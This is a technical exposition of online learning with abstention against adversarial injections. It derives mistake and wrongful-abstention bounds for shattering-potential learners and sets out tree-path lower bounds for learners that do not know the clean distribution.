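When the learner abstains, the left side is at least $1.2\,\rho_k(V)$, so $\sigma_k(V,x)$ must be at least $0.2\,\rho_k(V)$. But if $x$ is itself a clean draw, $x$ and the $k$ fresh draws are simply $k+1$ independent draws, and the average of $\sigma_k(V,x)$ is exactly $\rho_{k+1}(V)$. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with average $m$ reaches a level $a$ with probability at most $m/a$. Hence

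$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{the learner abstains on } x] \leq \frac{\rho_{k+1}(V)}{0.2\,\rho_k(V)} = 5\,\frac{\rho_{k+1}(V)}{\rho_k(V)}.$$

This inequality is why the learner starts at level $d$, the highest level. There the numerator is zero, because the class shatters no set of $d+1$ points, so a clean example triggers an abstention with probability zero. At a lower level $k$, the learner has brought $\rho_{k+1}$ down to $T^{-(k+1)}$ or less, while $\rho_k$ is still above $T^{-k}$. The ratio is below $1/T$, so a clean example triggers an abstention with probability at most $5/T$. At level 0 the disagreement region has probability at most $1/T$.

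Goel and colleagues allow up to $T$ rounds at each level and conclude that the expected number of wrongful abstentions is at most $6d$, or 60 for $d = 10$. But there are only $T$ rounds across all levels, and the chance of a wrongful abstention is at most $5/T$ on each round, so the same argument gives an expected total of at most 5, whatever the VC dimension.

### Counting mistakes at every level

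At level $k$, the shattering probability starts at 1 or below, and the learner leaves the level once it reaches $T^{-k}$. Each mistake multiplies it by less than 0.6. The number of mistakes at that level is therefore at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{k \ln T}{\ln(5/3)} \right\rceil,$$

which for a million rounds is about $27k$. Summing over the levels gives a total of order $d^2 \log T$.

The published theorem bounds the expected mistakes by $d^2 \log T$, but the constant is slightly too small. The proof starts its sum at level 2, as if the learner predicted at level 1 only when the label was certain. But the 0.6 rule also applies at level 1, as is explicit in Heinzler's restatement of the algorithm. For thresholds, where $d = 1$, the theorem's bound with natural logarithms is 13.8 mistakes in a million rounds, but an adversary that keeps injecting the midpoint of the gap can force 20 before the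 learner reaches level 0.

The learner can't avoid these mistakes by being more careful at level 1. If clean examples are uniform and each rule gives label 1 to a single point, a learner that predicts only outside the disagreement region would again abstain every time. Under the 0.6 rule, the learner makes at most one mistake. It predicts 0 each time because label 1 would reduce $\rho_1$ from 1 to 0.

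Counting every level from $d$ down to 1 gives about $0.98\,d(d+1)\ln T$ mistakes. For $d = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the bounds for the ten levels add up to 1,495, while the published formula gives 1,382. The correction does not change the order of growth.

Much of this total comes from a threshold that is stricter than necessary. The learner stays at level 10 until $\rho_{10}$ falls to $10^{-60}$. If $\rho_9$ is still 1 at that point, abstentions at level 9 would already have been rare when $\rho_{10}$ was $10^{-6}$, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. The learner may therefore make 270 mistakes at level 10 when it could have moved to level 9 after 27. Goel and colleagues suspected that their analysis was loose and conjectured that the right dependence on $d$ is linear. They suggested that a learner might achieve this by choosing its level afresh on each round.

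### One potential for all the levels

Blanchard and colleagues proved the conjecture in November 2026 with a learner that doesn't choose a level at all. It adds up all the shattering probabilities, with weights that grow geometrically, into the weighted shattering potential

$$\Theta_\beta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V),$$

where $\beta > 0$ is a number that the learner sets in advance. When $x$ arrives, the learner computes the two values that the potential could take, $P_0 = \Theta_\beta(V^{x\to 0})$ and $P_1 = \Theta_\beta(V^{x\to 1})$. It abstains if both exceed $\tfrac{3}{4}\Theta_\beta(V)$ and otherwise predicts the label with the larger value. It updates $V$ only after a mistake. (Both bounds below survive this economy, which means the learner never needs a label from a round on which it abstained.)

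In the interval example, the potential is $1 + \beta + 0.01\beta^2$, or about $10^{10}$ for $\beta = 10^6$. Labelling the new point 0 would leave the potential almost unchanged, while labelling it 1 would reduce the potential to about $5 \times 10^7$ at most. The learner predicts 0, as before. The largest term in the sum acts as the current level, and a different term can become the largest as soon as the ratio of two shattering probabilities falls below $1/\beta$.

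For every $\beta > 0$ and every adaptive adversary, this learner satisfies

$$\text{Mistakes} \leq \frac{d \ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Wrongful abstentions}] \leq \frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

**Mistakes.** At the start, each $\rho_k$ is at most 1, so the potential is at most $1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^d$, which is at most $(1+\beta)^d$. It never falls below 1, because the target always remains in $V$ and so $\rho_0(V) = 1$. When the learner makes a mistake, the true label is the one with the smaller value, and that value is at most three quarters of the old potential. After $M$ mistakes,

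$$1 \leq \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^M (1+\beta)^d.$$

Taking logarithms gives the bound on $M$. No step involves probability, so the bound holds on every possible stream, whatever the adversary does.

**Wrongful abstentions.** The inclusion-exclusion inequality holds at each level. Multiplying it by $\beta^k$ and adding up the levels gives

$$P_0 + P_1 \leq \Theta_\beta(V) + \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \beta^k \sigma_k(V,x).$$

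For $k = 0$, $\sigma_0(V,x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in the disagreement region and 0 otherwise. The sum stops at $d-1$ because $V$ cannot shatter $d+1$ points. If the learner abstains, the left side exceeds $\tfrac{3}{2}\Theta_\beta(V)$, so the sum on the right exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\Theta_\beta(V)$.

If $x$ is a clean draw, the average of $\sigma_k(V,x)$ is $\rho_{k+1}(V)$, as before. The average of the whole sum is therefore

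$$\rho_1(V) + \beta\,\rho_2(V) + \dots + \beta^{d-1}\rho_d(V) = \frac{\Theta_\beta(V) - 1}{\beta} < \frac{\Theta_\beta(V)}{\beta}.$$

By Markov's inequality, the sum exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\Theta_\beta(V)$ with probability at most $2/\beta$. This bounds the probability that the learner abstains on a clean example, given everything that happened before it, so the expected number of such abstentions over $T$ rounds is at most $2T/\beta$.

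The weights are geometric because of the averaging step. If clean examples often extended a shattered set of size $k$, shattered sets of size $k+1$ would be common. The potential already counts those larger sets, with $\beta$ times the weight of sets of size $k$, so such examples would add little relative to its current value.

An adaptive adversary gains nothing from knowing the past. It can bring $V$ to any state by choosing which mistakes to provoke, but the bound of $2/\beta$ holds for every $V$, and the adversary must decide whether a round is clean before it sees the draw. Goel and colleagues note that a learner that knows $D$ can also handle an adversary that chooses the target as it goes, as long as some hypothesis always fits all the labels.

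### The price of fewer abstentions

Setting $\beta = T$ gives $O(d \log T)$ mistakes and at most 2 expected wrongful abstentions, which confirms the linear dependence on $d$. For $d = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the mistake bound is

$$\frac{10 \times 13.82}{0.2877} \approx 480.$$

Raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 3/4 does not explain the improvement over 1,495. With a cut-off of 0.6, the same proof bounds the weighted learner's mistakes at about 270, which is lower than the bound with 3/4, and its wrongful abstentions at 5. A lower cut-off makes each mistake more informative but makes the learner abstain more readily.

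The learner can reduce its wrongful abstentions cheaply, because the mistake bound grows only with the logarithm of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Mistakes, at most | Expected wrongful abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | 640 | 0.02 |

In the last row, Markov's inequality implies that the learner has at least a 98% chance of completing a million rounds without a wrongful abstention. Goel and colleagues have a similar version of their learner, with stricter thresholds at each level, but its published mistake bound for the same confidence is about 2,250.

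A learner can also make fewer mistakes by accepting more wrongful abstentions. Montasser restates the 2023 guarantee for a learner allowed to abstain on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rounds, which gives order $d^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes and order $\varepsilon T$ wrongful abstentions. With the weighted potential, setting $\beta = 2/\varepsilon$ reduces the mistake bound to order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. For fixed $\varepsilon$, neither mistake bound depends on the length of the stream.

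### Thresholds under a uniform distribution

For thresholds, the whole calculation fits in a line. Suppose clean examples are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the cut-off lies in a gap of width $w$. A fresh draw falls in the gap with probability $w$, and thresholds never shatter two points, so

$$\Theta_\beta(V) = 1 + \beta w.$$

An example inside the gap splits it into two parts. The cut-off is in the left part under one label and in the right part under the other. The learner abstains if the shorter part is long enough, and otherwise predicts the label that corresponds to the longer part.

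The midpoint is the point at which it is most inclined to abstain. Both labels would then leave a potential of $1 + \beta w/2$, and the learner abstains if

$$1 + \frac{\beta w}{2} > \frac{3}{4}(1 + \beta w), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad w < \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

The learner predicts everywhere in the gap as long as the gap is at least $1/\beta$ wide. Suppose $\beta = 1{,}000{,}000$ and the adversary always injects the midpoint, with its cut-off chosen so that every prediction the learner makes there is wrong. Each mistake halves the gap. Before the twentieth injection the gap is $2^{-19}$ wide, or about 0.0000019, so the learner still predicts. After the twentieth mistake it is about 0.00000095 wide, and the learner abstains without penalty on any midpoints injected during the rest of the stream.

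By moving slightly away from the midpoint, the adversary can cause two more mistakes, for a maximum of 22. The general bound for $d = 1$ is 48. It is based on each mistake removing only a quarter of the potential, whereas a mistake on a wide gap removes about half.

The learner rarely abstains on clean examples, because it abstains only when the gap is less than one millionth wide. On average, fewer than one clean example falls in that gap over a million rounds.

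On thresholds, the disagreement-based learner makes no mistakes and abstains wrongly about 28 times, without needing to know $D$. Knowing $D$ therefore mostly exchanges one kind of error for another on this class. It matters much more on classes with an infinite star number.

### Between independent draws and a full adversary

The weighted learner does nearly as well as any learner could on independent draws alone. The table compares the guarantees for $d = 10$ and a million rounds.

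| Stream | Learner | Mistakes | Expected wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent draws only | Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's strategy | at most 144 expected | none |
| any injections, $D$ known | level by level | at most 1,495 | at most 5 |
| any injections, $D$ known | weighted potential | at most 480 | at most 2 |
| every example adversarial | any learner that must answer | 500,000 expected, on unions of five intervals | none |

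Protecting against any number of injections raises the upper bound on errors from 144 to about 482, a little over three times as high. Both bounds are proportional to $d$ and grow with $\log T$.

No learner can improve on that growth for every class. *Expected Worst Case Regret via Stochastic Sequential Covering* shows that some classes force expected mistakes of order $d \log T$ even when all the examples are independent draws. The same lower bound applies to a learner's combined count of mistakes and wrongful abstentions on a clean stream, because a predictor that copies the learner and guesses whenever it abstains makes at most that many mistakes. Knowing the distribution doesn't help, since the hard examples come from the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$. The proof has a small constant, 0.01 in the basic case, so it establishes the rate of growth but doesn't rule out a figure smaller than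 480.

The bound of 480 mistakes still holds even when the adversary injects on every round. The learner may then abstain hundreds of thousands of times, but none of these abstentions counts as an error. A learner that had to answer could expect to make 500,000 mistakes on the same stream, because unions of intervals include the thresholds, so the midpoint attack works on them too.

An ordinary online learner is better for classes whose Littlestone dimension is well below 480, such as the rules that give label 1 to a single point. Structure in the class can also make up for not knowing $D$. For example, the neighbour rule on unions of five intervals makes at most 5 mistakes and at most 257 wrongful abstentions. Whether 480 mistakes and 2 wrongful abstentions would be preferable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The weighted learner's advantage is that it works for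 any class of finite VC dimension.

### How much the learner has to know about the distribution

The guarantees assume that the learner can calculate shattering probabilities exactly. Edelman and Goel call this a very strong form of access, because the learner can query the exact value of any function of $D$. Obtaining these probabilities by straightforward sampling would take $T^{O(d)}$ draws. At level 10 with a million rounds, the level-by-level learner must detect when a probability has fallen to $10^{-60}$. Computing the weighted potential requires similar precision, since the term $\beta^k \rho_k(V)$ can matter even when $\rho_k(V)$ is as small as $\beta^{-k}$.

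Yu and Blanchard consider the assumption strong in theory and in practice. Standard results on learning from independent draws don't need it, because a learner that picks any hypothesis consistent with its data will do well on future draws, whatever the distribution. But in the injection model, the learner would have to know in advance how the patients or road scenes it will meet are distributed, in enough detail to cover combinations of ten that almost never occur together.

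Yu and Blanchard note that the 2023 learner would have similar guarantees if it used estimates within about 5% of the true shattering probabilities instead of the exact values. The 5% is a relative error, so a probability of $10^{-60}$ would have to be estimated to within $5 \times 10^{-62}$.

Instead of knowing $D$, the learner could use a supply of examples known to be clean, and it could need far fewer of them than the figure of $T^{O(d)}$ suggests. A million draws contain about $2.8 \times 10^{53}$ different sets of ten, and the learner can check what fraction of these sets its version space shatters. The sets overlap, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent sets, but the fraction is still correct on average.

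Yu and Blanchard turned this into a guarantee for a modified level-by-level learner. On each round, the learner chooses its level by comparing the estimated probabilities of neighbouring levels, which avoids relying on estimates too small for its sample to support. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, it needs blocks of about $2000d^2/\varepsilon$ clean draws, and the number of blocks grows with the logarithm of $dT/\varepsilon$. Against an oblivious adversary, it makes fewer than $5d^2 \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes and, in expectation, at most $18\varepsilon T$ wrongful abstentions.

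For $d = 10$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the learner uses 185 blocks of 200 million draws, or 37 billion in all. It makes fewer than 3,454 mistakes and, in expectation, at most 18,000 wrongful abstentions. These numbers are hardly practical, and the proof's constants are not optimized. But apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of draws grows only with the square of $d$, whereas straightforward sampling would need exponentially many draws in $d$.

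Even when the learner knows $D$ exactly, on each round it must work out how likely the version space is to shatter sets of every size up to $d$, for both possible labels. Computing the weighted potential would typically take time exponential in $d$. Blanchard and colleagues describe their algorithms as information-theoretic, meaning that they establish how few errors are possible if running time is ignored. Goel and colleagues had already asked whether an efficient learner exists for linear classifiers, even when the clean examples follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian.

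A learner that has neither $D$ nor a set of examples known to be clean has only the stream, where any example may be an injection. Edelman and Goel proved that on some classes of VC dimension 1, such a learner's total mistakes and wrongful abstentions must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, while a learner that knows $D$ keeps the total to order $\log T$.

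## Paths in a tree: what it costs not to know the distribution

The lower bound uses a class of paths in a tree. With this class, an adversary can force any learner that doesn't know the clean distribution to make about 433 expected errors over a million rounds, counting both mistakes and wrongful abstentions. A learner that knows the distribution makes at most one error on the same streams. This gap exists even though the class has VC dimension 1, the learner sees every label, and the adversary fixes its injections in advance.

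### A class of paths

The examples are the nodes of a rooted tree in which every node has infinitely many children. Each hypothesis corresponds to a path from the root down to some node. It labels the nodes on that path 1 and all other nodes 0.

This class shatters any single node except the root, since some paths pass through it and others don't. It shatters no pair of nodes. If neither node lies above the other, no path passes through both, so they can't both have label 1. If one lies above the other, every path through the lower node also passes through the upper one, so the upper node can't have label 0 while the lower has label 1. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

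The class combines two easier ones. Along a single branch, it behaves like thresholds, with label 1 down to some depth and 0 below it. Among the children of a single node, it behaves like rules that label one point 1, where a learner that always predicts 0 errs at most once. But the adversary can repeat the one-point problem at every depth. Once the learner finds out which child is on the path, the adversary can move on to that child's children, about which the learner knows nothing.

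Abstaining wherever the label is uncertain doesn't solve the problem either, because the star number is infinite. A path that stops at some node can be extended to any one of its infinitely many children without changing the labels of the other children.

### A thousand blocks, one of them clean

Edelman and Goel, in *Optimal Lower Bounds and New Upper Bounds for Sequential Prediction with Abstention*, announced the lower bound that their 2026 paper proves in full. Let $B = \sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. (If $T$ is not a square, the adversary rounds $B$ down and fills the leftover rounds with injected repeats.) Before the stream starts, the adversary does three things:

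1. It draws a secret path. Starting at the root, it sets aside $B$ children of the current node, picks one of them uniformly at random as the next node on the path, and continues for $B$ levels.
2. It divides the stream into $B$ blocks of $B$ rounds. Every example in block $i$ is an independent uniform draw from the $B$ children set aside at level $i$, exactly one of which has label 1.
3. It picks one block uniformly at random to be clean and makes that block's distribution the clean distribution $D$. It injects the examples in all the other blocks, drawing them in advance from those blocks' own distributions.

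A stream of nine rounds with $B = 3$ shows the pattern. The letters in a node's name give the route from the root, so BC is a child of B. The secret path runs through B, BC and BCA.

| Block | Examples, in order | True labels | Origin (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, A | 0, 0, 0 | injected |
| 2 | BB, BC, BA | 0, 1, 0 | clean |
| 3 | BCB, BCA, BCB | 0, 1, 0 | injected |

Nothing in the examples or labels distinguishes block 2 from the others. If the adversary had made block 1 or block 3 the clean one, the learner would have been equally likely to see the same nine rounds.

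### Why every answer costs about one in a thousand

**Abstaining.** The learner's decisions can't depend on which block is clean, because the stream looks the same in every case. On average, one in every $B$ of its abstentions therefore falls in the clean block:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Wrongful abstentions}] = \frac{1}{B}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{all abstentions}].$$

With $B = 1{,}000$, each abstention adds 1/1,000 to the expected number of wrongful abstentions, so a learner that abstains 50,000 times over the whole stream makes 50 wrongful abstentions in expectation.

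**Predicting.** Some predictions are safe. The learner knows the label of any node it has already seen, and once the child with label 1 has appeared in a block, all the other children in that block must have label 0. The risk comes from a new child that arrives before then. If the learner has seen $j-1$ of the children, all with label 0, the child on the path is equally likely to be any of those left. The new one therefore has label 1 with probability

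$$\frac{1}{B-j+1} \geq \frac{1}{B}.$$

The learner errs with this probability if it predicts 0, and at least as often if it predicts 1 while two or more candidates remain. On such a risky round, it loses at least 1/1,000 in expectation whether it predicts or abstains.

A block of 1,000 draws from 1,000 children contains about 632 different ones. On average, about 433 of these appear no later than the child with label 1, which gives about 433 risky rounds per block. (Each child other than the one with label 1 appears this early with probability about $(1-e^{-2})/2 \approx 0.432$.) The expected loss is then at least 0.433 per block and 433 over the 1,000 blocks. In general it is about $0.43\sqrt{T}$.

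The Edelman and Goel proof uses a rougher count, which gives at least

$$\frac{(1-1/e)^2}{2} - \frac{1}{B^2} \approx 0.2$$

per block and about 200 in total. The order of growth is the same.

A learner that abstains on every risky round makes no mistakes but wrongly abstains 433 times in expectation, all within the 1,000 rounds of the clean block. A learner that predicts 0 on every risky round never wrongly abstains, but it errs once in every block where the child with label 1 appears, or about 632 times in all. Neither switching between these strategies nor randomizing can bring the total below 433, because the bound of 1/1,000 applies to each risky round separately.

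A learner that knows $D$ can recognize the clean block from its examples. It abstains on every other block, where abstentions are not penalized, and predicts 0 on each new child in the clean block until it sees label 1, so it makes at most one mistake. On these streams, a single example known to be clean would also be enough, because it would identify the parent node and therefore the block.

The loss of 433 is an average over the adversary's random choices, so for any learner, at least one fixed path and choice of clean block gives a loss of at least 433. The class is the same for every horizon, but the clean distribution changes because a longer stream needs more children at each level. The bound therefore limits what a learner can guarantee over all distributions at a given horizon. It doesn't describe how errors accumulate on one fixed distribution as the stream gets longer.

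### Fewer wrongful abstentions, many more mistakes

A bound on total errors doesn't settle whether a learner could keep one kind of error very low while making only moderately more of the other. A learner that knows $D$ can do this. At VC dimension 1, with the weighted potential from the previous section, it can halve its bound on wrongful abstentions by accepting only about 2.4 more mistakes.

Yu and Blanchard proved that an uninformed learner has no such bargain. Their theorem also uses tree paths. For every horizon $T$, every learner and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, some oblivious adversary forces

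$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Mistakes}] \geq \frac{T^{\alpha}}{32} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Wrongful abstentions}] \geq \frac{T^{1-\alpha}}{2}.$$

For a million rounds, this gives the following values:

| $\alpha$ | Expected mistakes, at least | or expected wrongful abstentions, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 500,000 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 15,811 |
| 1/2 | 31 | 500 |
| 3/4 | 988 | 16 |
| 1 | 31,250 | 0.5 |

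If a learner that doesn't know $D$ guarantees fewer than 16 expected wrongful abstentions, some adversary can force it to make at least 988 mistakes in expectation. Halving the permitted number of wrongful abstentions doubles the number of mistakes an adversary can force. To guarantee at most 2 expected wrongful abstentions, the learner must risk about 7,800 mistakes, whereas a learner that knows $D$ can give the same guarantee with at most 48.

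The proof uses an adversary tailored to the learner, whereas the random blocks work against all learners at once. Suppose that the learner makes at most $A$ wrongful abstentions in expectation against every oblivious adversary. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm, so it can work out in advance how likely the learner is to abstain or predict on any stream. It builds the stream one stretch at a time:

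1. It considers what would happen if the rest of the stream consisted of random children of the last node on the path so far, chosen from $4T$ of them.
2. Those draws could all be clean, so the learner can't expect to abstain on more than $A$ of them. Within about $2A$ rounds, there must be a round on which it predicts with probability at least 1/2.
3. With so many children to draw from, the example on that round repeats an earlier one with probability at most 1/4. The learner therefore predicts on a new child with probability at least 1/4. The adversary can fix the examples in the stretch so that this remains true.
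4. If the learner predicts 0 on the new child with probability at least 1/8, the adversary runs the path through that child, which makes its label 1. Otherwise the learner predicts 1 with probability at least 1/8, and the adversary runs the path through a child it hasn't shown. Either way, the learner errs with probability at least 1/8.
5. The adversary moves down to the next node on the path and starts a new stretch.

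The stream has room for about $T/(2A)$ stretches, which gives at least $T/(32A)$ expected mistakes after allowing for rounding.

Every example in the finished stream can be an injection, in which case the learner could have abstained on all of them without any wrongful abstentions. But it couldn't risk this during the stream, because at the start of each stretch the remaining examples might have been clean.

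### Several trees with one hidden block

These results concern VC dimension 1. Blanchard and colleagues extended the hidden-block argument to any VC dimension $d$ by using several separate trees. A hypothesis picks one path in each tree, independently of its choices in the other trees. The class can shatter a set with one node from each tree, but no set with two nodes from the same tree, so its VC dimension is the number of trees.

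In each of the $L$ blocks, the examples come from a uniform mixture over the trees, with $b$ possible children in each tree. The adversary secretly picks one block at random and makes its mixture the clean distribution. Because all the trees share this hidden block, the clean rounds have a single fixed distribution, as the protocol requires, and the expected penalty for an abstention is only $1/L$, whichever tree the example came from.

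The theorem covers any horizon $T \geq 32$ and any whole-number budget $A$ from 1 to $T/32$. For each VC dimension $d$ there is a class on which every learner faces an oblivious adversary that forces either more than $A$ expected wrongful abstentions or

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Mistakes}] \geq \frac{1}{1024}\min\left\{\frac{dT}{A},\, T\right\}.$$

Suppose $d = 10$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $A = 100$. The construction uses ten trees with 160 children each, in 625 blocks of 1,600 rounds. A learner that keeps to its budget abstains at most $100 \times 625 = 62{,}500$ times in expectation over the whole stream. But about 434,000 rounds are risky, so it must predict on at least 371,000 of them in expectation. Each of those predictions is wrong with probability at least 1/160, so the learner makes at least about 2,300 mistakes in expectation.

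The formula gives only 98. The proof counts one round in eight as risky, although the true share is about 43%, and rounding the numbers of children and blocks reduces the result by further factors.

The minimum in the formula appears because mistakes can't outnumber rounds. If the budget is smaller than $d$, the adversary uses only $A$ trees, which is enough to force mistakes on a fixed share of all rounds. The proof then brings the VC dimension up to $d$ by adding isolated points that never appear in the stream.

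Setting $A$ to about $\sqrt{dT}$ balances the two kinds of error. For $d$ up to $T/1024$, the expected total is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{dT}}{1024}.$$

Blanchard and colleagues also give a learner whose total is of order $\sqrt{dT}$ against oblivious adversaries, so the lower bound has the right rate. However, the bound is very weak at practical sizes. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, it guarantees only about three errors. It would not exceed the 2026 upper bound for a learner that knows $D$ until about 80 billion rounds.

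Counting the risky rounds directly gives a much larger figure. With ten trees, 316 children in each and 316 blocks of 3,160 rounds, every risky round adds at least 1/316, and the expected total is at least 1,368. The table compares the direct count with the guarantees of the weighted potential for $T = 1{,}000{,}000$.

| VC dimension | Total with $D$ known, any class | Total with $D$ unknown, tree paths, direct count | Same, from $\sqrt{dT}/1024$ |
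|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 50 | at least 433 | at least 1 |
| 10 | at most 482 | at least 1,368 | at least 3 |

So the gap between the two kinds of learner already exists at a million rounds, although the published constant is too small to show it.

### What exactly is separated

A learner that knows $D$ can keep its expected total to order $d \log T$ on every class of VC dimension $d$, even against an adaptive adversary. Without $D$, a learner cannot avoid a total of order $\sqrt{T}$ on some classes of VC dimension 1, even with full feedback and an oblivious adversary. Hiding labels or letting the adversary react can only make the learner's task harder, so the lower bound applies in those settings too.

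The difference grows quickly with the length of the stream. If the stream is 100 times longer, the guarantee for a learner that knows $D$ rises from 50 to 66 at VC dimension 1, while the total that tree paths force on a learner that doesn't know $D$ rises from 433 to about 4,300.

Not knowing the distribution does this damage only when the stream also contains injections. If every example is an independent draw from $D$, a learner can keep its expected mistakes to order $d \log T$ without knowing $D$. The logarithm becomes a power of $T$ when the learner has to work out from a contaminated stream what ordinary examples look like.

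A total of order $\sqrt{T}$ is a vanishing share of all rounds, so the lower bound doesn't rule out learning. But that total can be a large share of the clean rounds. In the single-tree stream, only 1,000 of the million rounds are clean, and the learner that abstains whenever a round is risky abstains on 43% of the clean ones.

On thresholds, the disagreement-based learner keeps its expected total to order $\log T$ without knowing $D$. Thresholds and tree paths both have VC dimension 1, so some other property of a class must determine how well a learner can do when it doesn't know $D$. Edelman and Goel leave open what that property is.

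## VC dimension one, rectangles and half-planes: learners built for particular classes

On tree paths, any learner that doesn't know the clean distribution can be forced to make an expected total of order $\sqrt{T}$ errors. Goel and colleagues had already proved upper bounds within a logarithmic factor of that total for two learners, one that works for every class of VC dimension 1 and another for axis-aligned rectangles. Edelman and Goel extended the principle behind both learners to half-planes. All these learners need full feedback, and their guarantees hold even against adaptive adversaries.

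### A tree behind every class of VC dimension one

Ben-David (2015), in *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, proved that the hypotheses in any class of VC dimension 1 can be represented as paths in a tree once their labels are rewritten. The new label is 1 where a hypothesis disagrees with a fixed hypothesis $f$ in the class, called the reference function, and 0 where it agrees. The examples can then be arranged in a tree so that the 1s of each hypothesis form an initial segment, which is an unbroken stretch of one branch starting at the top.

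For thresholds on $[0,1]$, the reference can be the rule with cut-off 0, which labels every point 1. The threshold $h_a$ disagrees with it exactly on the points below $a$, so the tree is the interval itself, with one branch.

In the proof, $y$ is above $x$ if every hypothesis that disagrees with $f$ at $x$ also disagrees with $f$ at $y$. This order could fail to be a tree only if some $x$ had two examples $y$ and $z$ above it, neither above the other. A hypothesis that disagrees with $f$ at $x$ would then disagree with $f$ at both $y$ and $z$. Another would disagree at $y$ but not at $z$, a third at $z$ but not at $y$, and $f$ itself at neither. These four hypotheses would shatter the pair $y$ and $z$, so the VC dimension would be at least 2.

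From here until the discussion of rectangles, "label" means the rewritten label. The deepest example with label 1 determines the labels of all examples above it and all examples on branches that don't pass through it. Only the labels of examples below it are still unknown.

### Counting what a mistake would settle

Let $p$ be the deepest example with label 1 so far. Call a past example unresolved if it has label 0 and lies below $p$. (Before the first 1 appears, every past example with label 0 is unresolved.) In terms of the tree, the 2023 learner treats a new example $x$ as follows:

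1. If the labels seen so far settle the label of $x$, it predicts that label.
2. Otherwise it counts the unresolved examples that do not lie below $x$.
3. If there are at least $\alpha$ of them, it predicts 0. If there are fewer, it abstains.

If the learner predicts wrongly, the target's path runs through $x$. The examples counted in step 2 are then on the wrong branches, so each mistake resolves at least $\alpha$ examples. Each round adds at most one unresolved example, so the learner makes at most $T/\alpha$ mistakes. The published bound is $2T/\alpha$, but the factor of 2 is unnecessary because the number of unresolved examples starts at zero.

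Along a single branch of the tree, all unresolved examples lie below $x$, so the count is always zero. Thresholds correspond to a single branch, so on them the learner never predicts inside the gap and is the same as the disagreement-based learner. Among the children of one node, by contrast, the count rises with each child that turns out to have label 0, and after $\alpha$ such children the learner starts predicting 0 for the rest.

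Goel and colleagues measure uncertainty by counting the past examples whose labels are unresolved, and they ignore the 0s when deciding which examples those are. An injected 0 can then only raise the count, which makes the learner less likely to abstain. To lower the count, the adversary has to inject examples with label 1, and these all lie on one path. A more obvious measure would remove each past example in turn and check whether all the others, including the 0s, determine its label. On a clean stream, the share of examples that fail this check is an unbiased estimate of the probability of the disagreement region. But an adversary can distort this estimate by injecting examples with label 0, because each one settles the label of everything below it.

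### Attackable points

The bound on wrongful abstentions comes from counting attackable points. A clean example is attackable if some set of correctly labelled injections could make the learner abstain on it after the learner has seen all the other clean examples.

At most $\alpha + 1$ examples in any set are attackable for the tree learner. Among those with label 1, only the deepest can be, since it settles the labels of the others. Among the attackable examples with label 0, let $v$ be one that branches off the target's path as high up as any. Suppose that some injections make the learner abstain on $v$. The deepest known 1 must then lie above $v$. It also lies above every other attackable 0, because those branch off at the same place or further down. None of them lies below $v$, or the label of $v$ would have settled theirs. So the learner counts all of them in step 2, and since it abstains,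 there are fewer than $\alpha$. Adding $v$ and the deepest 1 gives at most $\alpha + 1$. (The published lemma has $\alpha$, which omits the deepest 1. On thresholds two examples can be attackable even with $\alpha = 1$.)

If at most $m$ examples in any clean set are attackable, the exchangeability argument used for the star number bounds the expected number of wrongful abstentions by $\sum_{n=1}^{T} \min(1, m/n)$. The bound also holds against adaptive adversaries, because the definition of attackable allows for the worst possible injections.

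Edelman and Goel point out that the argument has to run over a full list of $T$ clean draws, including any that never reach the learner, because an adversary could stop allowing clean rounds once a particular example has appeared. That example could then only be the last clean one, so the clean examples that reach the learner would not be exchangeable.

The target must still be fixed in advance, since the count compares all the examples with one path.

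For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, setting $\alpha = \sqrt{T/\ln T} \approx 269$ gives at most 3,717 mistakes and about 2,490 expected wrongful abstentions. The published formulas, $2T/\alpha$ and $\alpha \ln T$, give about 7,430 and 3,720. Either way, both errors are of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$. On the previous section's hidden-block stream, the same learner makes about 460 mistakes and 150 wrongful abstentions in expectation, a total of 610. No learner can average a total below 433 on that stream.

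The parameter $\alpha$ also controls the trade-off between mistakes and wrongful abstentions. Yu and Blanchard observe that, for any $a$ between 0 and 1, a threshold of $T^{1-a}$ gives order $T^{a}$ mistakes and $T^{1-a}\log T$ wrongful abstentions. This matches their lower bound for tree paths at every such $a$, apart from the logarithm.

### Rectangles

An axis-aligned rectangle in $p$ dimensions gives label 1 to the points whose coordinates each lie between that coordinate's two limits. The class of these rectangles has VC dimension $2p$. The learner keeps the smallest rectangle that contains all the examples with label 1 so far. The true rectangle always contains this one.

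The learner predicts 0 until it sees an example labelled 1. After that, it predicts whenever the past labels determine the answer, as they do for every point inside the box. For any other new example $x$, the box would have to stretch to include $x$ if $x$ had label 1. The learner counts the past examples that have a coordinate outside the current box's range but inside the stretched box's range. If there are at least $\alpha$ of them, it predicts 0. Otherwise it abstains.

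Suppose the box is $[2,4] \times [1,3]$ and the new example is $(6,2)$. A past example at $(5,9)$ counts because its first coordinate lies between 4 and 6, even though it is far above the box. A past example at $(5,2)$ with label 0 would prove that the new example also has label 0, since any rectangle that contains the box and $(6,2)$ also contains $(5,2)$.

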